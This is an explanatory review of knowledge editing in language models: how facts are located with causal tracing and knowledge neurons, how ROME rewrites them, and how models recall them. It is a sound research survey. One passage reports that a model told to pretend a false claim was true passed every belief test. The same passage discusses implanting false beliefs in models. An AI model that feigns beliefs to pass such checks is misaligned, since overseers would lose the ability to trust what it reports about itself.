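# Knowledge editing in language models: locating facts, rewriting them, and what this shows about controlling behaviour

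## What a fact is in a language model

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing what a language model outputs about a particular fact by altering the model itself, without retraining it from scratch. A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. After "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that rewrites one such fact by making a small change to one part of the network. Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's outputs then matched the new location even for prompts worded very differently from the sentence used in the edit, such as one about travelling to the tower from Berlin.

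An engineer could easily change the tower's location in a database by finding the right row and overwriting it. A language model instead memorises facts implicitly across many parameters that nobody can simply read, as De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) pointed out in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. To see what an edit changes, one needs a rough picture of how the model gets from the prompt to "Paris".

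### From a prompt to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer name may take several. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used in much of the early editing research, has 48. Each layer adds something to the vector at every token position and passes the sum to the next layer. This running sum is called the residual stream.

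For one token position, the update at layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention and m is the output of its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. At the last word of the prompt, "of", it can draw on the vectors at "Eiffel" and "Tower". It only works backwards, though. The vector at "Tower" cannot draw on "is located in", so whatever the network computes about the tower at that position, it computes before the words that ask for a location have any influence. The MLP layer, by contrast, processes one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

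After the last layer, the model scores the final position's vector against every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Because all the layers write into the same stream, researchers can apply this scoring step after an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest at that point. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, did this with GPT-2 XL and the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In this example, the answer emerged late and in stages. "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42.

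A language model's weights are the numbers that training produces, chiefly the entries of the matrices in its attention and MLP layers, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the temporary numbers it computes for one input, and they are gone when the run ends. A fact that the model can recall across prompts must therefore depend on the weights, but researchers can observe the recall only in the activations. The distinction also matters for controlling behaviour, because a change to the weights affects every later prompt, while a change to the activations must be reapplied on every run.

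### Facts as triples

Most editing research writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), so the running example is (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. *MQuAKE* (2023), a test of editing methods, writes this as (s, r, o → o*). A factual association is the corresponding link inside the model from a subject and relation to an object.

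The format is convenient because a researcher can turn a triple into a prompt and check one short answer, but it leaves out some knowledge. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) drew their facts from Wikipedia articles and did not use triples, because the relations in real text were often too complex for them.

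A triple also has a direction. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" asks for the object, and "Which famous tower is in Paris?" asks for the subject. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the source text, even though they could pick the right answer from a list equally well in either direction. What a person would consider one fact may be two associations in a transformer, and an edit written as a triple addresses only one of them.

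### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

If facts depend on the weights, the MLP layers are a natural place to look, if only because of their size. They hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Leaving out small constant terms, an MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer) computes

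FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are the two weight matrices, and f is the nonlinear function, often one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K is a key and the matching row of V is a value. The layer compares x with every key. A good match gives a large coefficient, a poor match gives a small one or zero, and the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. In Geva and colleagues' illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value pushes the output towards "while".

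To test this reading, they sampled ten keys per layer from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, which has 4,096 keys in each layer. For each key they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial. One key in the first layer, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers the patterns had more to do with meaning, and a key in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

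The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into scores over the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the word that came next in the passage that best matched the key. In the lower ten layers it almost never was. From layer 11 upwards the rate climbed to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. That is far above chance, but the great majority of values still do not name the next word. The memory cells also act together, so a single cell is unlikely to stand for "Paris". A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 cells in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every cell in it.

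Meng and colleagues kept the key-value idea but applied it to the layer as a whole. For them the key is the entire pattern of activations in the middle of the MLP, and the second matrix maps that pattern to a value. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, a set of teaching notes, explain how one matrix can store many such pairs. Build it as a sum:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

If the keys all have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying W by k₁ makes every term vanish except the first, and the result is exactly v₁. A matrix can also store more pairs than it can have perpendicular keys, but with some error. In this picture, the Eiffel Tower corresponds to a direction, its stored properties correspond to the output vector, and adding a new fact means adding another term. When keys point in nearly the same direction, changing what one retrieves can also change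 what the others retrieve.

Keys that respond to the word "substitutes" or to television detect patterns in text. The idea that the same mechanism stores facts about particular subjects is a further hypothesis, and none of this evidence yet shows that the tower's location is in an MLP layer.

### What "the model knows" can mean

The claim that a language model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris might mean that it produces that statement when prompted, that it uses the fact in reasoning, or that something inside it encodes the fact. A model can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them, and much of the disagreement about editing arises because researchers have tested different ones.

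Production is the easiest to measure. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares how researchers talk about language models with philosophers' definitions of knowledge, and finds that most studies use a fill-in-the-blank test. If a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", it counts as knowing the capital of Germany. But the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Production can also be pretence. In an experiment described in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a model told to pretend that a false claim was true scored 100% on four tests meant to detect belief.

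A stricter test of whether a model knows a fact is whether it can use the fact in reasoning. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) give the example that a model that learns Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also treat Jack as the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. Fierro and colleagues formalise a strong version of this standard, in which a model believes p only if it also believes everything that follows from p and nothing that contradicts it. No human meets that standard. A more usable version, which they derive from the philosopher J. L. Austin, requires only that the model believe the relevant consequences, and only with high probability. For the tower, these would include which country a visitor must travel to and which river runs nearby. Fierro and colleagues also found that researchers change standards partway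 through editing studies. They typically use a single correct completion to decide what a model knows before the edit, then judge the edit by whether it survives rewording.

The case for encoding is that models often hold information they fail to produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions to three models and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's activations whether an answer was correct. It ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on the model's output probabilities. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A standing objection to such classifiers is that they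 can pick up information that plays no part in the model's behaviour.

Calderon and colleagues avoided that objection by testing encoding through the model's outputs. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing word, or a question placed after that passage. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first working through intermediate steps. Requiring all four answers is strict, and some of the gap comes from the reverse questions, but a wrong answer is still poor evidence that a fact is missing. Training can also close part of the gap. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), rewarding a model for its own rare correct answers made those answers reliable without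 adding new knowledge.

An edited model can also stop producing a fact under normal prompting but still contain enough information to recover it. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) edited three models with five different methods, then trained a prefix of 16 artificial input vectors to bring back the original answers. They tested the prefix on edited facts that were not used to train it, so it could not simply have memorised the answers. It restored the unedited model's top prediction in about 80% of cases, compared with 49% for a prefix made of ordinary text.

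In ordinary usage, a person can only know what is true, so a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not know that the tower is there, even if it consistently acts on the idea. Researchers who implant false facts therefore tend to speak of belief instead, and of belief depth when they ask how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training.

### Why anyone wants to edit facts

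The first motive for knowledge editing was maintenance. De Cao and colleagues observed that models learn errors in training and that correct facts go out of date, as when a country gets a new head of state. Retraining a large model is too expensive a way to fix one answer. In their example, a question-answering model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and they changed its weights so that it answered "Windhoek", aiming to leave its other answers alone. In 2026, Baser and colleagues list much the same reasons, along with the removal of personal information. Their own result casts doubt on that last use, because an edit has only hidden a private address if a clever prompt can bring it back.

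Meng and colleagues also had a scientific motive, to understand how large networks work. They treated editing as a test of theories about where facts are stored. If a certain layer stores a fact, then rewriting that layer should rewrite the fact.

People concerned with AI safety saw wider uses for knowledge editing. In *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong from late 2022, Thibodeau explained that he had studied ROME with a proposal called Retargeting the Search in mind. The proposal is that a capable model may search internally for good plans, and that engineers might one day find the criterion guiding that search and replace it with a better one. He thought existing editing methods were much too finicky for this, and noted that ROME's inventors had never claimed otherwise. Other safety researchers want to control what a model believes about the world, for instance by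 replacing its knowledge of dangerous subjects with harmless falsehoods. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had such uses in mind when they tested whether models genuinely believe the facts researchers implant in them.

These hopes depend on the answers to three questions. Can researchers change a fact so that a model reasons from the new version, or do they only change what it repeats? If they succeed, what does that prove about where the fact was and how the network used it? Does any of this carry over to a model's goals and values? The third question is the least settled. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual beliefs and acknowledged that they had not tested beliefs about what is right or desirable. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) have since reported in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical later training can adopt different values,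 depending on which documents about their intended character they were first trained on. That method shapes values by training on a large body of text, rather than by finding a value in the weights and rewriting it.

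## Finding where a fact is handled: causal tracing

One way to look for a fact inside a network is to train a probe, a classifier like the one Gekhman and colleagues used, on the activations at one place. Even if the probe can extract "Paris" from the vector at "Tower", the model may never use that information. The probe may also have learned the pattern during its own training, in which case the result tells us about the probe rather than the language model. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call this a common dilemma of the method.

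A probe shows only a correlation, so to test for causation, a researcher changes the activations at one place, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the model's answer changes.

### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in the ROME paper, applies such interventions to every part of the network in turn. It is a form of activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Here a "state" means the residual stream at one token position after one layer.

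In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and the researcher saves every state. In the noised run, the researcher adds large random numbers to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" before the first layer, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. The model still has the rest of the prompt, which indicates that the answer is a city, but has lost most of the information about which building is meant. The third run uses the same noisy subject, but the researcher overwrites a single state with its saved clean copy and lets the model finish the computation. Repeating the third run for every layer and position produces a map of the effect of restoring each state. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model needs 480 restorations.

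Write P(o) for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, P\*(o) for its probability in the noised run, and P\*,h(o) for its probability in the noised run with state h restored. Then

total effect: TE = P(o) − P\*(o)

indirect effect of h: IE = P\*,h(o) − P\*(o)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring one state raises it again. As an invented example, suppose P(Paris) is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the noised run, and 0.6 after the researcher restores the state at "Tower" in layer 15. The total effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0.5, so restoring that one state recovers five-eighths of the lost probability.

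The indirect effects of individual states do not add up to the total effect. The state in layer 15 feeds the state in layer 16, so restoring either one may bring back much the same information. A high indirect effect means that the information passes through that state, and there can be many such states along one route.

### The 2022 results

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, repeating each run ten times with different noise. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. This drop of 18.6 percentage points is the average total effect.

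Two regions of the map stood out. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15, so restoring one vector, well before the end of the prompt, undid almost half of the damage.

They then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring the output of one layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points at the last subject token, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

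To test what the MLP layers contribute, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at a subject token but held the MLP outputs at that position to their noised values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such contrast. A plausible reading is that the low-layer states identify the subject and the middle MLP layers add something the model needs in order to answer, after which the state no longer depends on those layers. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve stored properties of a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

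Results for individual facts vary considerably around these averages. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". It was "Mitsubishi" for the location of Mitsubishi Electric and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. Niu and colleagues found that many factual traces do not show two distinct regions.

The layer where the effect peaks can also depend on the prompt's wording. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower fact in GPT-2 XL with three prompts. The peak was at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a sentence calling the tower an iconic structure. These few hand-picked prompts show that the peak can move, but not how often it does. All three layers are in the second quarter of the network, which is consistent with a broad region handling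 the fact. But the shifting peak complicates the choice of layer for a method such as ROME, which edits only one.

### Repeating the experiment in other models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They found the same two regions in both, although attention in the first few layers played a larger part. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen-based ones, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to factual recall than the MLP layers did.

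Masked diffusion language models provide a harder test because they use the text on both sides of each token. They start with masks (blank tokens) where the answer should go and fill them in over several steps. When such a model processes "Tower", it can use the later words "is located in", which GPT-2 XL cannot do because it reads from left to right. If the early region were only a by-product of reading in that order, it should disappear in diffusion models.

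Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced two pairs of models of similar size: LLaMA-3-8B with the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, a diffusion model whose training started from Qwen's weights. To compare models with different starting probabilities, they divided each fact's indirect effect by its total effect, which would give 62.5% in the invented example. All four models had an early region at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, where MLP outputs contributed most. Early attention also made a secondary contribution in Qwen and Dream, in line with the result of Choe and colleagues.

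The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. This might have been partly because they assigned lower probabilities to their answers, so Park and Jo compared facts that both models in a pair recalled with similar probability. The gap remained at every probability level. For facts with a clean probability above 0.9, the peak was 86% in LLaMA and 49% in LLaDA. For facts between 0.4 and 0.5, it was 78% and 14%. Three further pairs gave similar results, except that a small diffusion model called DiffuGPT-m peaked at the first subject token.

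Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, looked at the same region in LLaDA more closely. They replaced the subject with mask tokens, which appear constantly in the model's training, instead of adding noise. Restoring layers 0 to 8 at the subject recovered 0.936 of the lost probability. Attention in layer 0 alone recovered 0.238, the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.781, and the two together recovered 0.943.

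They then let the subject positions in layer 0 attend only to the words of the relation, which preserved 84% of that layer's attention effect. The early MLP layers of LLaDA therefore receive a mixture of the subject and the question about it. In GPT-2 XL, the question cannot reach the MLP layers at "Tower". The two kinds of model handle the fact in roughly the same place but do different things there, so similar causal tracing results are weak evidence that two models use the same mechanism.

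### What the choice of method builds in

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a damaged run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse experiment removes activations from a clean run, or replaces them with damaged ones, to test whether the original activations are necessary for the answer. The two experiments can identify different components.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace". An attention head carries "Nobel" to a neuron, which combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to restore the behaviour, so the sufficiency test finds only the neuron. The necessity test also finds the head and the two word vectors, because damaging any of them breaks the circuit. But if two components do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, so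 a necessity test can miss both.

Sufficiency also depends on which tokens the researcher left undamaged. A restored state at "Tower" can bring back "Paris" only because the words indicating that the answer is a city are intact. When Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects shrank somewhat, though the peak at the last subject token remained.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, requires stronger evidence for claims about circuits. Restoring the activations should bring the behaviour back, removing them should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should hold on new examples. Park and Jo met the first two conditions for their two main diffusion models. To test removal, they set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero, ten layers at a time, and measured how far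 the right answer's probability fell. Ranking the layers by this drop gave nearly the same order as tracing, with correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream.

The results of causal tracing can also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with swapping in a different one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They built 145 pairs of factual prompts and traced them in GPT-2 XL. The middle-layer MLP peak was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap.

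They suggest that noise gives the model inputs unlike any it was trained on, and so may disrupt more than its recall of the fact. They found some evidence for this in a different task, where the smaller GPT-2 has to complete a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. In normal runs, the attention heads that copy the answer put 58% of their attention on the correct name. When the names were swapped, the same heads still worked but copied the other name. When noise was added, they split their attention almost evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

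Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are false, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave a sharper peak than noise. The two methods also remove different information. Noise can hide what kind of thing the subject is, whereas swapping in the Colosseum still leaves a famous landmark in a European capital, so the swap traces only what distinguishes the two subjects.

Researchers must also decide how many layers to restore at once. Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and found only a weak peak. They then restored several neighbouring layers at once and compared the effect with the sum of those layers' separate effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of restoring them together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. Layers may jointly perform a computation that none of them can perform alone, and restoring a window also stops damaged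 information from entering between its layers. The 6.6-point MLP effect from 2022 came from restoring ten layers together, so it cannot be assigned to any one of them.

Guo and colleagues found a more misleading case of this problem. When they restored ten layers at a time, LLaDA had a second peak at the subject, in layers 18 to 25. When they restored one layer at a time, no MLP layer in either peak recovered more than about 0.03. They then restored the early layers but held the late ones in their damaged state, and recovery fell from 0.946 to 0.019. The late layers are needed to pass on a result that the early layers have already produced, although the ten-layer windows had made them look like a second place where the model retrieves the fact.

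The result also depends on how the effect is measured. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a chosen wrong one, which cancels out anything that raises both equally. With noise, the last subject token had 1.74 times the combined effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by score difference. The evidence that the last subject token is special is therefore weaker under the second measure. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), a more recent study of models that send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, also uses score differences, comparing "Virginia" with "Milan" as the location of Virginia State Route 33.

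For facts that change over time, *PRISM Edit* (2026) corrupts the subject and the date separately to trace the contribution of each.

### Knowledge neurons

A rival method, older than causal tracing, looks for facts in much smaller parts of a model. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for individual neurons that express a fact. They defined a neuron as one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP layer, so it measures how well the input matches one of the keys that Geva and colleagues described. They studied BERT, an older transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. Their version had 12 layers, each with 3,072 of these neurons.

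For each neuron, they calculated an attribution score:

Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄)/∂w] dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. In effect, the calculation raises the neuron from zero to its normal level and adds up the resulting changes in probability. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. They repeated this for differently worded prompts about the same fact and kept the high-scoring neurons that most of the prompts shared, to discard neurons that respond to a particular phrasing.

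Across 27,738 facts, Dai and colleagues found about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. They also tried to replace facts by changing the values attached to the facts' neurons. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

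The results for BERT (top layers) and GPT-2 XL (middle layers) seem to conflict, but the two experiments examined different positions in the text. Dai and colleagues considered only neurons at the blank, where the model produces its answer, so they could not have found a region at the subject. Differences in method may add to the disagreement. Meng and colleagues applied the same kind of gradient score across whole prompts in GPT-2 XL and got scattered maps with no clear peak at the last subject token. Park and Jo, however, found that a simpler gradient score on whole MLP outputs in diffusion models agreed closely with tracing.

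Niu and colleagues objected more fundamentally that these neurons track word patterns and do not store knowledge. They applied the method of Dai and colleagues to English grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun. It worked just as well as it had for facts. One neuron in BERT turned up in every word pair with "these" or "those", and another in most pairs with "this" or "that". These grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons, and the method localised them about as sharply.

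Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" and "both" less likely, as expected of a neuron for grammatical number. It also made "scattered" less likely, which no rule of grammar explains, since English allows both "scattered rioting" and "scattered showers". However, "scattered" appears more often with plural nouns, and Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects how often words occur together. Suppressing the neurons they found also had little effect, reversing the model's choice between the grammatical and ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

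The weak edits are evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons contains a fact, but those neurons may still contribute to recalling it. The argument from word patterns is harder to settle. Dai and colleagues collected web texts that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, and found that the neurons responded most to texts that state the relation between them. The neurons for Dublin as the capital of Ireland responded strongly to a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and weakly to one recommending Dublin as a destination. This rules out neurons that merely detect "Dublin" near "Ireland". But only the first sentence contains the word "capital", so neurons that detect slightly longer word patterns would respond in the same way.

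## How a fact is recalled, step by step

Causal tracing shows that information needed for "Paris" passes through the vector at "Tower". It doesn't show how the model gets from that vector to a single predicted word at the end of the prompt. A model may also store a fact in its weights but fail to retrieve it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) starts from the example of a model trained on sentences such as "The capital of X is Y", which may complete "The capital of X is" correctly but fail on "The capital of X:".

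One experiment separated learning a fact from retrieving it by training two models in two stages. One model first saw each fact in five forms, while the other saw the same facts only as statements. Both then received identical training on new facts, all written as statements. The two models recalled the new facts almost equally well from statements, but the five-form model did much better on the other forms. It had learned how to answer those kinds of request before it learned the new facts.

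Jang and colleagues then examined the models' internal state just before the answer. Changing this state could switch recall of an already learned fact on or off, and the same change worked for other facts and other relations, such as capitals and currencies. Changing the state only while the models learned the new facts also altered how well they later recalled those facts. Learning and recall are therefore distinct but not independent processes.

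*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for setting an MLP's weights so that it stores a chosen list of facts without training. A transformer block can then use that MLP to recall the facts. This proves that an MLP can store facts, though a trained model might organise its facts differently.

### From "Tower" to "Paris"

The most influential account of retrieval comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. It has three steps:

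1. **Enrichment.** The early and middle MLP layers add many properties of the subject to the vector at its last token. At "Tower", these might include Paris, France, iron and Gustave Eiffel.
2. **Transfer of the relation.** Attention brings information from "is located in the city of" to the last position of the prompt.
3. **Extraction.** Attention at the last position draws on the enriched vector at "Tower" and writes out the property that fits the relation.

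The model has to load the properties in bulk at "Tower" because it cannot yet use the later words that specify which one is needed.

Geva and colleagues tested this account with a method called attention knockout. In each attention layer, every position gives a score to each position it can draw on, and the layer converts the scores into weights:

weight ∝ exp(score + M)

Normally M is zero for all earlier positions. To stop the last position from drawing on "Tower", the researcher sets M to minus infinity for that pair of positions, which makes the weight exactly zero. The rest of the network runs as usual. Researchers use causal tracing to find states that can restore an answer, and knockout to find transfers of information that the answer depends on.

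The experiment used about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, and blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the last position's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its access to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the subject's properties do. The method can miss information that has already crossed between two positions in layers below the block. Blocking several layers at once reduces this problem but does not remove it.

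To test enrichment, they scored the vector at the subject's last token against the whole vocabulary and took the top 50 tokens. They counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero reduced it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. This measure counts related words, which may not be true properties of the subject. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

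Geva and colleagues studied extraction by checking what each attention layer wrote at the last position. In 68.2% of prompts, the top token of at least one attention layer's output was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention layers were not just copying the most prominent item from it. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When they gave the attention layers a version of the subject's vector from early in the network, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

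Attention layers retrieve facts, but their weights seem to store some too, as MLP layers do. An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and have their own weight matrices. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's matrices by themselves linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. Choe and colleagues also used knockouts and confirmed that early attention contributes to recall in Qwen and DeepSeek models. Editing only an MLP layer may therefore leave part of a fact unchanged.

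For some relations, extraction is close to a single linear operation. Kowshik and Feucht describe an experiment that approximated it as

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the subject's vector, o is the vector just before the answer, and the matrix W and vector b are the same for every subject. For the relation "is located in the city of", one matrix would take the Eiffel Tower to Paris and the Colosseum to Rome. The approximation worked very well for some relations, such as the gender associated with an occupation, and less well for others, such as a company's chief executive. The researchers also used it in reverse. Adding W⁻¹(o′ − o) to a subject's vector should make the model give the answer o′, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar. This worked slightly better than replacing the vector with that of a real guitarist, which is good evidence that the model itself reads the subject's vector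 in roughly this way.

### Several contributions to one answer

In the three-step account, the query at the last position specifies one property, and attention retrieves it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They studied prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". Some components raise the scores of words connected with the tower, such as "France", "Paris" and "iron". Others raise the scores of countries, such as "France", "Pakistan" and "China". "France" ends up with the highest score because both groups raise it.

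They calculated how much each head adds directly to a given token's score, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum and the final scoring step is close to linear. A head's output is also a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so they could divide its contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation. They called a head a subject head if the first part was more than ten times the second, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head if it fell in between. The MLP layers at the last position were a fourth source, and they raised the scores of many countries without raising the correct one more than the others.

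Subject heads often supply a property that is irrelevant to the relation in the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball". The output of relation heads is largely independent of the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the activations of the leading relation heads with those from other prompts, performance did not fall on average.

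The paper illustrates the principle with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, and a separate part adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The score for "false" is always 1.5, so neither part can do the task alone. The number 12 scores 2 for "true" and passes, while 8 scores 1 and fails.

The dataset was small and handwritten, and the method counts only direct contributions to the answer, so it can miss a head that helps by influencing later layers. There were also early signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Even so, the result changes the account of the third step, because much of the selection happens when the contributions are added up, and no single component has to find the matching property by itself.

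The same circuit offers a partial explanation of why models struggle with reversed questions. It reads from "Eiffel Tower" and writes "France", but no part of it does the reverse. Chughtai and colleagues describe this evidence as indirect, though it fits the weaker results on reversed questions that Calderon and colleagues found in much newer models.

### Trying to reverse-engineer the lookup

Neither account explains how the early MLP layers turn a name into a set of properties. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work this out neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding*. They again used Pythia-2.8B and studied a very simple kind of fact, whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

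They first removed the parts of the model that the task did not need. In what remained, attention in layers 0 and 1 combined the athlete's first name with the surname, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 converted the result into a sport. This reduced network was 86% accurate on a filtered set of names.

The difficulty is that the two parts of the name arrive as a sum. Suppose a neuron simply adds up evidence from first names and surnames, and activates for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It must then also activate for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. To avoid this, the network needs something like a logical AND, which a single neuron can compute as

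max(0, michael + jordan − 1)

where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The result is 1 only when both are there.

Their simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each compute such an AND and then write out everything the model knows about the athlete. The third post in the Google DeepMind team's series reports several tests that this hypothesis failed. The hypothesis predicts that the five MLP layers work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them significantly damaged recall. It also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. But when the team disabled neurons one at a time and tested nine facts the model knew about Michael Jordan, mostly different neurons mattered for different facts. The only pair of facts with even a moderate correlation was the year the NBA drafted him and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because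 both answers are years.

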